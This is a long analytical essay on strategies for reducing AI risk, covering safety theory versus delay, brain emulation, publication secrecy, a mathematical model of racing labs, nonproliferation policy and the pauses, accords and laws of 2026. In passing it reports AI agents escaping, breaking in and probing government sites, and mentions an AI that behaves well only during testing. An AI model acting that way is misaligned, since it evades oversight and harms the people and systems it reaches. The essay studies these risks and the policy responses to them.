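Yudkowsky classifies speeding up safety theory as a local strategy, slowing AI down as a majoritarian one, and halting it as a unanimous one. Safety theory was the obvious place to start because it was a local strategy and so few people worked on it.

Suppose the theory needs 200 person-years of work and 10 people work on it, so it will take 20 years. Suppose also that AGI needs 100,000 person-years and 10,000 people work on it, so it will take 10. A donor who wants the theory to be ready in time can hire 10 more theorists, which shortens the work on the theory to 10 years, or persuade 5,000 AI researchers to give up their careers, which delays AGI to 20. These figures are invented, and researchers are not interchangeable, but the real fields also differed greatly in size.

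The contrast between a ban and a completed theory is sharper when a single project decides the outcome. If 99 of 100 projects obey a ban, the one that ignores it will finish first and be the decisive one, whereas a completed theory has to reach only the winning project.

This reasoning assumes that safety research does not speed up AI development, but some of it does. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human judgements partly for safety. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and the sales attracted money for larger models. If a method brings safety forward by one year and AGI forward by two, there is one year less to get safety ready before AGI arrives.

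AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists common reasons for dismissing restraint. One is that a massive number of people would have to agree to it. Another is that an early delay gains little, because safety work may be most useful just before someone builds a dangerous AI. The second objection was fair in 2008, when a year's delay would have given a few theorists another year without a powerful AI to study. In 2026 the same point is a reason to value delay more, because a much larger field would have another year to work on systems that already cause trouble.

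### Whether to push for brain emulation first

Whole brain emulation was a harder case than safety theory, because the same research could make the world safer or more dangerous. In an informal poll at a workshop linked to the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of participants said emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. They seem to have preferred it mainly because they feared a hard takeoff. In a 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon suggested that people could use what they know of human psychology to choose whose brain to copy and to design institutions that give the copies good incentives. Many copies of fast emulations could then monitor later AIs that were less like humans.

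Yudkowsky doubted that emulation could come first. He argued that anyone able to scan a brain neuron by neuron would have far more computing power than an AI needs, and probably better cognitive science too. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747, when it would be easier to build the 747. He also questioned whether an upgraded brain would stay sane, since changes in brain chemistry can trigger schizophrenia.

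In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that even a well-funded push for brain emulation could instead lead to neuromorphic AI, which imitates some of the brain's organisation but not accurately enough to reproduce a person. Eth (2017) compared neuromorphic AI with emulation and with AI designed from scratch, and reported that Bostrom considered it the least safe of the three. It would be messier than an AI designed from scratch and, unlike an emulation, would not have the motives of a particular person.

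Bostrom also pointed out that emulation would not be the last step. AI is ultimately more powerful, so people and their emulations would still have to survive a second transition, from emulation to AI. Some invented probabilities show how much this matters:

| What comes first | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| AI designed from scratch | 0.50 |
| Neuromorphic AI | 0.30 |
| Emulation (0.9), followed by a safe step to AI (0.8) | 0.72 |

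Let *s* be the chance that a push for emulation succeeds, and suppose that a failed push leads to neuromorphic AI. The push is better than leaving things alone, which would lead to AI designed from scratch, if

0.72*s* + 0.30(1 − *s*) > 0.50,

so *s* has to be above about 48 per cent. If emulations handled the later step no better than people would, the 0.8 would fall to 0.5 and the whole route to 0.45, and no push would be worth making.

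There was little reason to put *s* so high. By 1986 biologists had mapped the 302-neuron nervous system of a small worm, but decades later nobody could fully reproduce the worm's behaviour in software.

Writers also disagreed about timing. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* concluded that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a 20-year delay would let the same money run about 1,000 times as many emulations on the first day. But Bostrom noted that a later arrival would leave more time to learn how to control superintelligence. He thought that hurrying emulation could do harm if it was going to precede AI anyway. The argument for early emulation matters most to people who fear a sudden jump, while the argument for delay matters most to people who think that preparation is going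 well.

Eth took a more selective approach, arguing for better nanoscale probes for recording inside the brain because emulation needs that detail more than neuromorphic AI does. This is a sensible use of differential technological development, since it promotes research that mainly helps the safer technology.

Progress in AI has since settled, for practical purposes, whether AI or brain emulation will come first. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 85 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and emulating it would take more than a wiring diagram. AI capability is doubling every few months, so a donor has almost no chance of making emulation arrive first.

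### Why a decisive first project made secrecy attractive

Researchers can also change who gets a technology first by choosing what to publish. Suppose that a careful team will build the first AGI in 10 years and a careless rival will build one in 11. The careful team's schedule depends on a shortcut that would save the rival two years. If the team publishes it, the rival finishes in nine years, a year before the careful team. If the first AGI decides the outcome for everyone, publishing the shortcut could be catastrophic.

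Muehlhauser applied this reasoning to the Singularity Institute's own work. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he wrote that much of the technical agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons that one might hide the DNA sequence of a "synthesized supervirus". He still wanted a public document on the problems that were safe to share, such as how to formalise what people would value on reflection and how to model the speed of takeoff. People who became convinced that Friendly AI mattered kept asking about the research agenda, and the institute had explained little of it. The document would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of Muehlhauser's and about $40,000 for other contributors.

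The supervirus comparison overstates the danger of most theory. Someone with the right laboratory could make a virus from its DNA sequence, but a theory of stable goals has no effect without a working AGI. The comparison better fits the careful AI design that Yudkowsky expected to be most of the work.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, and a team that gets only one try especially needs critics. Donors have to take the work on trust. One reader of Muehlhauser's proposal was uncomfortable with it and asked whether other Friendly AI organisations censored less. MIRI went further in 2018 and made non-disclosure the default for its new research. When it reported limited progress two years later, outsiders had little evidence for judging why.

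### The case for openness

Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, and Joel Pitt made the opposite case in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They thought nobody could guarantee a Friendly AGI, and that developers should instead improve the odds. They wanted AGIs to learn ethics through long contact with people and to improve themselves slowly at first, with humans closely involved. They also wanted to start soon, because the same ideas would advance more slowly on 2012 computers than on 2032 computers. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* makes a similar argument for early emulation.

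Goertzel and Pitt could support openness because they expected to have time to correct mistakes. Thousands of people can study and repair an AGI that takes years to become dangerous. If it takes only a weekend, they will have copies of a dangerous system and too little time to fix it. The two sides therefore disagreed about how fast takeoff would be at least as much as about the merits of open research.

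OpenAI, founded in December 2015, began with a different argument for openness, that it would prevent the concentration of power. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have an AI superpower. On this view, a decisive project is dangerous even if it is careful. But sharing AI widely removes that danger only if the AIs can keep one another in check, which a sudden takeoff would prevent.

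### Short-term gains and long-term costs

Bostrom examined the dispute in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness was mostly good in the short term. Any number of people can use a piece of software at once, so giving it away spreads the benefits at little cost. The effect on research was less certain, because companies invest partly in the hope of a temporary monopoly. But they also have reasons to publish, such as attracting talented researchers who want to build a reputation.

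The long-term harms come from closer competition. Suppose a lab has finished a powerful AI but needs six more months to design and test its safety controls. With a one-year lead it can stop and do the work, but with a three-month lead it would finish three months behind. Bostrom made a similar argument about controls that reduce performance. A lab far ahead might accept a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least for a while, but a lab with close rivals could not.

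He agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one developer takes all the benefits. He was less convinced that many AIs would restrain one another, since competition among modern humans did not save the other human species that once lived beside them. If many developers start from the same open code, their AIs may also share a flaw.

The effect of openness on small groups depends on whether ideas or computing power are scarce. Suppose one group of 1,000 people competes with 100 groups of 10. If everyone shares ideas and the winner only has to add the last one, each group's chance is roughly proportional to its size, and the small groups together have a 50 per cent chance. Size matters more if each group has to discover everything alone. If chances are then proportional to the square of group size, the small groups together have about a 1 per cent chance. Open research therefore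 helps a small group most when there is plenty of spare hardware and one insight is missing, which is the scenario Yudkowsky feared. If computing power is scarce, openness about algorithms mainly helps companies and governments that can afford the chips.

Computing power did become scarce, but this comparison leaves out the effect of published weights. Unlike a scientific paper, they let a small group use a model it could never have afforded to train, though the group still cannot build the next one.

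Bostrom also considered having labs start open and become closed later, because what they published early would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. He objected that a lab's openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI if the lab can reverse it. OpenAI took roughly this course. In a 2016 email that the company published in 2024, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-4 and disclosed little about how it had trained the model.

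Even people who fear a decisive project can support some kinds of openness. Bostrom favored sharing safety methods, because they help any lab without revealing much. He also favored openness about a project's goals and governance, which might reassure rivals enough that they take fewer risks. He thought outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capability, because developers deceive themselves more easily about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works.

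### What withholding a model buys now

If one project decides the outcome, it hardly matters who gets weaker models afterwards. But when many labs are building AI, people can still use a model that is months behind to do harm, and that model keeps spreading after the leading labs have moved to newer ones.

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best models by about four months. If every leading lab keeps its weights secret, the world gains about that much time. If only one developer does so, the gain is usually smaller. On Epoch's index, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 was only about one month of progress ahead of Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot had released two months earlier. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 to itself, another developer would probably have released a comparable open model soon.

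A delay of one to four months may still be worthwhile, depending on how people use the time and how much harm one bad actor could do afterwards. If each organisation with a dangerous model has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing an incident, 10 such organisations together have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one incident in a year. If the model is open and 10,000 users each carry the same risk, the expected number is about 10 incidents a year. At $10 million per incident, the annual damage would be $100 million, which is probably less than the benefits of such a widely used model. But if one incident could kill millions of people, no commercial benefit would justify releasing it openly.

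### Three answers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for nonproliferation, on the model of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They fear that AI could let terrorists carry out attacks that only great powers could manage before. Their plan has three parts:

- Governments keep track of advanced chips, through shipping records, inventories and chips that report their location.
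- Labs and governments protect the weights of the most capable models from theft.
- AI companies detect and refuse dangerous requests, as firms that make DNA to order can refuse to supply known pathogens.

This plan gets some support from a point Bostrom made in 2002, that bans are especially hard to enforce on technologies that do not need rare materials or large factories. AI looked like such a technology then, but frontier training now requires huge numbers of chips from a few manufacturers. The plan is weaker once a model exists. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive, and chip controls do little to stop someone who needs only enough chips to run a finished model. Better security also cannot recover weights that a developer has published. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all states have an interest in keeping such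 capabilities from terrorists, which might persuade China to restrict its own open models. If China does not, the policy will leave out several of the leading open-weight developers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience over nonproliferation. They argue that the best defences against misuse are usually outside the model. A model cannot distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, but an email provider can block suspicious messages and a bank can check an unusual payment. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation would concentrate AI in a few companies, so one flaw could affect everyone who relies on them.

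Their position assumes that a bad actor can do serious damage, but that society can recover and learn from it. The record on hacking so far is compatible with this assumption. Hugging Face defended itself with an open model in July 2026, and faster updates would have removed much of the danger from GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Resilience is a less convincing answer to an engineered disease because, as Bostrom pointed out, making an organism that spreads by itself might become cheap while protection stayed very expensive.

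Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET and a former OpenAI board member, proposed a middle course in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). When a capability first appears, only a few companies can afford to build a model that has it, but the cost then falls until many others can. Toner calls the period in between an adaptation buffer. She argues that governments should use it to prepare rather than try to extend it forever, because extending it would require increasingly intrusive controls as the cost fell.

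| Answer | Harm one bad actor could do | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Catastrophic, even for a small group | A few governments and companies can keep control of chips and weights |
| Resilience | Serious, but society can recover | Defenders gain about as much from AI as attackers do |
| Adaptation buffers | Possibly catastrophic without preparation | People notice the danger early and can build defences in time |

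Toner's proposal best fits the evidence of a steady lag, but it depends on the length of the buffer. Four months is plenty for a browser company, which can release a fix within days, but far too short for a hospital or water company that may need years to replace old software. Labs can lengthen the buffer by giving defenders access first, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. If defenders get a model three months before its general release and open models match it four months after it, the buffer is seven months. It would be much shorter if progress sped up or if the lab failed to notice what its model could do.

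The answers can be combined because the possible harm differs by skill. For most hacking, wide access to good models may help defenders enough to justify the risk. For pathogens, the case for withholding a model is much stronger, but a short delay is not enough. The first covid vaccines were approved almost eleven months after the genome was published, nearly three times as long as the recent lag of open models. Air filtration, stockpiles of protective equipment and screening of DNA orders have to be in place before the capability spreads. Much of this is close to what Bostrom recommended for biotechnology in 2002. A donor can pay for some of these measures without winning a political campaign, and they are useful whichever lab is ahead.

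## Awareness-raising, coordination and regulation

Awareness campaigns, agreements between rivals and laws all depend on persuading people, often many of them, whereas a donor can pay for air filters without changing anyone's mind. Early writers mostly ranked these persuasion-based options low, but by 2026 several of the same writers had moved them near the top.

### Why broad action ranked low

Yudkowsky's main reason was that he expected a political movement to need decades. A second reason was that a lawmaker in 2010 who wanted to prevent a dangerous takeoff would not have known which laboratory to inspect. If a dozen people with a new idea might decide the outcome, a law would have to cover every AI researcher in every country.

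Awareness-raising served mainly to find donors and researchers. Muehlhauser's 2012 *How can I reduce existential risk from AI* lists movement-building under "meta-work", along with earning money and improving one's skills. He allowed that some kinds of awareness-raising might later prove useful as political action. He included regulation and a ban on AGI among the direct options, each followed by "Or not?", but he did not know of any group campaigning for a ban that a donor could fund. One reader saw no point in even thinking about such political interventions and preferred to concentrate on what small groups could do.

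Some people hoped to persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously, since the unknown person with the decisive idea might be among them. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* started from this premise. Another post, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, describes a Singularity Institute study of scientists who gave up work they had come to think dangerous, or who turned to advocacy. One of them, Michael Michaud, had resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence partly because he worried it was dangerous.

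Persuasion could also backfire. Another reader of Muehlhauser's guide noted that the warning contains two claims, that AGI would be very powerful and that it would be dangerous. Researchers who already expect their own AI to be safe may believe only the first claim and work harder to build AGI. Later events gave this objection some support. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about AI risk, and both companies now compete to build the most capable models.

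The investment feared in an early AGI race was small by later standards. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* describes a scenario in which investors put $450 million into AGI projects over ten years, enough for about 1,500 person-years of basic research, and calls it one of the worst cases. At their planned rate for 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would together spend that much on capital projects every five and a half hours.

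### Shulman's case for arms control

The main exception was Carl Shulman, who worked with the Singularity Institute. His *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) took up a dispute about regulation. Some authors wanted governments to slow AI down to allow more time to make it safe. Their opponents replied that competition between countries would defeat any such regulation, and pointed to failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked how far that comparison holds. A year later, Yudkowsky and colleagues cited his paper when they included ways to avoid an arms race in a list of topics that deserved research.

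Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out the argument in more detail. They accepted much of the single-project assumption, but the leading project they described was run by a state. A government might gain a few months of sole access to advanced AI and use it to speed up all its other research. A rival a few months behind could then be several generations behind in technology, and the leader might be able to disarm even a nuclear power safely. Gaps of that length are common. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union and Britain had learned from the American project.

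AI also differs from nuclear weapons because developing it could itself cause a catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely. We therefore have little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a serious risk to everyone. An AI accident would harm the whole world, while the winner of a race to build AI would keep most of the gains. The states that worried least about accidents would tend to take the lead.

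Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. Deterrence can contain a new nuclear power, but an intelligence explosion anywhere would endanger every state, either by causing an accident or by letting the winner dominate the others. But they thought an agreement on AI would be harder to enforce. A bomb needs rare materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas AI seemed to need only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout each country. A state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might also become strong enough to ignore any punishment.

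The belief that one project could gain a decisive lead made a treaty both more valuable and harder to keep. The argument that it would be harder to keep has since weakened. Frontier training now depends on scarce chips and visible data centres, so inspecting it looks more like nuclear inspection than it did in 2011.

Two points from those years are also still relevant. A reader asked Shulman whether a corporate arms race deserved attention too. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* predicted that militaries would take over private projects, but said developers might move to a "safe haven" country that would protect them. A national law can also drive a company abroad, which is a reason for governments to agree on similar rules.

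### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about races into a mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's skill *c* is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is

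*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' precautions make no difference to the risk.

Cutting corners can change a team's score by at most 1. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. The payoffs also depend on enmity, *e*, which runs from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

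| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and its AI works | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster | 0 |

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They began with teams that don't know any team's skill, including their own. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

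In that case every team chooses the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. A win is worth *s* and a loss *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains it *se*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. Gain and loss balance when

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, no team gains by cutting corners, so every team chooses complete safety.

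If two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team dropped to 0.49, it would win 1 percentage point more often, and each extra win is worth about 0.5, a gain of 0.005. But half the time it would have won anyway, and those wins would be 1 percentage point less safe, a loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

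A team that knows only its own skill *x* chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. The most skilled team always wins. While *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)),

or 67 per cent in the example.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader only has to consider the team in second place. Let Δ be the gap in skill between them and *s* the leader's safety level. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore choose *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the runner-up has no reason to cut its safety and win, or complete safety if Δ exceeds *e*. This makes a close race very dangerous. With full enmity and a gap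 of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. The average chance over all possible gaps is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *μ* is at most *e*, which again gives 67 per cent in the example.

The next table applies the equilibrium formulas to five cases. The last three columns give the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
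|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Less enmity or a greater role for skill always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, for example, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams but only 0.5 per cent with five. This is because only unskilled teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely unskilled.

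Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. When there is little enmity between teams and skill plays a small role, it is safer for each team to know every team's skill than to know only its own, but the reverse is true when skill matters more.

They recommended building trust between teams, sharing discoveries, merging projects, and steering research towards methods where skipping precautions saves little time. They also suggested that teams agree to take more precautions than they would take in equilibrium.

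The value of such an agreement can be calculated from the paper's rules, although the paper does not state it. In the two-team example, each team has an expected payoff of 0.25 from the race, because it wins half the time and its AI works half the time. If both kept a promise of complete safety, each would expect 0.50. A team that cheated on an honest partner could expect at most 0.54, by cutting its safety level to about 0.82. So if discovery would restart the race, about a 15 per cent chance of discovery is enough to remove the gain from cheating. Cheating is more tempting when reducing safety does more to help a team win. With *μ* at 0.2, a cheater can expect a payoff of 0.82, and the chance of discovery has to be about 42 per cent.

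### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the first project to build AI determines the entire outcome, so nothing a rival builds later can do harm. If later AIs are dangerous too, the losing teams' precautions also matter, and an agreement between the two leading teams is not enough.

Armstrong and colleagues listed other simplifications in their model. Real teams have vague information about one another, dislike some rivals more than others, and do not know exactly how safe their own work is. They also adjust over time, so a race might end before it reaches the equilibrium. The model also excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) made their advice conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

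Readers who discussed the paper under the title *AI arms race* also suggested adding a government regulator and recognising that a product has to be safe in some respects to work at all. Companies that sell AI agents have learned this, since few customers want an agent that deletes their records. Commercial pressure does less to prevent dangers that customers never see, such as an AI that behaves well only during testing.

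By 2026 the leading labs knew a good deal about one another's AI systems from public rankings, and the top two were nearly tied. In the model, where labs trade safety for speed, a leader in that position takes almost no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic instead paused some of their work, so that trade-off doesn't fully explain how labs behave.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, still treated a race as one of the main ways coordination could fail, for much the same reasons Bostrom had given in his paper on openness. One remedy was better international institutions. Another was to prefer a path that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. Others feared such a single winner, and it could remedy the race only if everyone else had good reason to trust it.

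### Grace's case for slowing down

In 2022 Katja Grace challenged the habit of dismissing proposals to slow AI development. She observed that people worried about AI had been willing to attempt a superhuman AI of perfect goodness, but thought it unrealistic to ask others not to build a dangerous one. She argued that slowing down deserved the same ambition, without claiming that it was certainly right.

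She argued that economic pressure is weaker than people think. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. She also pointed out that coordination does not always require a treaty. Professional norms, similar local laws or a shared opinion that something is foolish can stop people from doing it.

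She then questioned whether AI is an arms race in the usual sense. In her simplest game, each of two players can build a weapon at a cost of 1, and a player who builds alone takes the other's property, worth 10. Let *d* be the chance that building destroys everything both players own.

| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −1 − 10*d* | 9 − 20*d* |
| Player refrains | −10 | 0 |

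If *d* is below 45 per cent, building is better whatever the rival does, and if it is above 90 per cent, refraining is. In between, each player wants to do what the other does. Grace worked through the case of 50 per cent and stressed that she had invented the payoffs.

In the range in between, awareness-raising has a purpose it lacked in 2012. Suppose that two governments put the danger at 30 per cent and evidence persuades both that it is 60. Each would now be glad to stop if it were sure the other would too, even though neither has become more generous. Persuading only one of them would do little good, because the other would still build.

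Critics in the safety field raised two objections to restricting AI companies. While companies hold back, chips and algorithms keep improving, so the eventual jump in capabilities may be larger. Restrictions may also fall hardest on companies that openly discuss AGI and its risks, while a sceptical company could avoid them by saying it is only building tools. A rule based on computing power or test results can answer much of the second objection, because it applies whatever a company calls its product. The first is harder to answer unless the limits also cover chips and research.

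### Pauses and promises in 2026

The escapes and break-ins of 2026 led companies to stop some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

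A pause of this kind needs only one company's cooperation, so it can start at once. The company can also end it whenever it likes, and rivals may catch up during the pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The same policy follows from the race model for a leader who fears the team in second place.

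Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to solve this problem in September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside the labs. Each lab can agree to this alone, and Anthropic did so.
- The industry coordinates the pace of progress. This needs every leading lab, and perhaps also governments, since competition law can forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop products.
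- Countries cooperate globally. This needs at least the United States and China.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the first step, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta was some months behind the leaders, close enough to gain if they slowed down and it did not. A public letter such as "Pacing the Frontier" needs only willing signatories, but it changes nothing until a company or government acts.

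The flagship releases of November showed little sign of a slower pace.

### Laws and international talks

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so it depends on each company choosing to comply.

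Voluntary promises are also common in arms control. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. They place agreements on a scale. At the top, somebody else checks whether a state complies. Below that, states report on themselves, and lower still they can only raise concerns with one another. The accord is above the bottom of this scale because it has auditors, but how far above depends on who chooses them, what they can see and whether they can publish it.

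The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not need the company's consent, though a company could keep a model out of Europe. European governments have also shown that they will delay parts of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* describes amendments that postponed the separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

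American states can regulate AI without the federal government. A bill such as Illinois's SB 315 has to pass only one legislature and, in most cases, be signed by one governor. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Even one state's law could affect what the leading labs do elsewhere, because they want to do business in the state and may find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. Congress could still override state laws.

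China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, which the US government calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* gave November as the deadline for the next exchange. This is consultation on the Uppsala scale. It binds neither government, but an incident channel could help each learn how dangerous the other thinks AI is, which matters a lot in Grace's game.

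| Measure | Whose cooperation it needs | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's own pause | One company | Slow its rivals |
| Outside evaluators in labs | Each lab separately | Reach labs that refuse |
| Industry pacing | All the leading labs | Stop followers from catching up |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Compel anyone |
| EU AI Act | EU institutions and governments | Control models kept out of Europe |
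| State laws | One legislature and governor | Bind foreign labs that stay away |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Limit anything without a further agreement |

Most of these measures need only a few companies or governments to act, the case that Yudkowsky's classification left out. Such groups can move within weeks, as they did in September, but the public attention that made these steps possible took years to build.

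### Whether a few labs are enough

In a September 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said he did not expect cooperation among a few projects to save the world. He thought that some of the leading labs would rather coordinate than cause a catastrophe, and encouraged them to try. But he expected somebody else to build or steal a similar AI within three months or two years. He imagined one lab building such an AI first, a second a year later, and then less careful companies, intelligence agencies and hobbyists. He believed that only a way to align a very powerful AI would help, and that nobody was close to finding one. He also doubted that public fear would be useful, because officials might decide that their own country had to build AGI first.

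An example with invented numbers illustrates his argument. Suppose 3 developers can build a dangerous AI in the first year, 13 by the second and 113 by the third, and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 94 per cent if the number stays at 3, but only 10 per cent if it reaches 113. If the first three cooperate and remove their own risk, the chance with 113 developers rises from 10 to 11 per cent.

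Anyone who accepts those numbers should want a halt that covers everybody. MIRI, which has moved from technical research to policy, published a detailed plan for one (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept the AI applications that are already safe. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries distrust each other. The plan needs their cooperation first, and then that of every other country with a significant number of chips.

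Kokotajlo's team wants a less drastic agreement. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80000_Hours, 2026) presents the team's "AI 2040" scenario, in which the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the power of AI widely and keep the process reversible.

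People who favour pacing a few visible labs can accept much of Yudkowsky's argument and still reject his conclusion. In the example, the danger comes mostly from the hundred developers who arrive in the third year. If the first three use their lead to win limits on chips and strengthen defences, and the total number of developers stays at 13, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 82 per cent. Frontier training is expensive enough to make this conceivable. Open-weight models are the weak point, because people could keep using models already published even if new training were limited.

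Opponents of slowing down doubt that China would keep its word. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if others slow down while it speeds up. The institute also considers AI unsuited to arms control because it is a general-purpose technology that inspectors can't count like missiles. This is a good argument against an unverified agreement, but a verified limit on both countries would not offer China the same gain and could even preserve the American lead. Inspectors also don't have to count AI models if they can count chips and data centres.

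Trump's objection is broader. He said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). He has accepted talks with China and voluntary promises from companies, but not a limit on progress. People who share his view put great weight on AI's medical and economic benefits and the danger of falling behind. They would be right if the risk of disaster were small. In Grace's game, a player who puts that risk at 10 per cent should build regardless of what the rival does.

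Better inspection cannot settle this disagreement. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. Governments first have to believe that the danger is large enough. Once they do, they will need ways to check chips and training runs without revealing many other secrets, and engineers will need years to develop and test these methods. A donor can fund that engineering now, before politicians agree.
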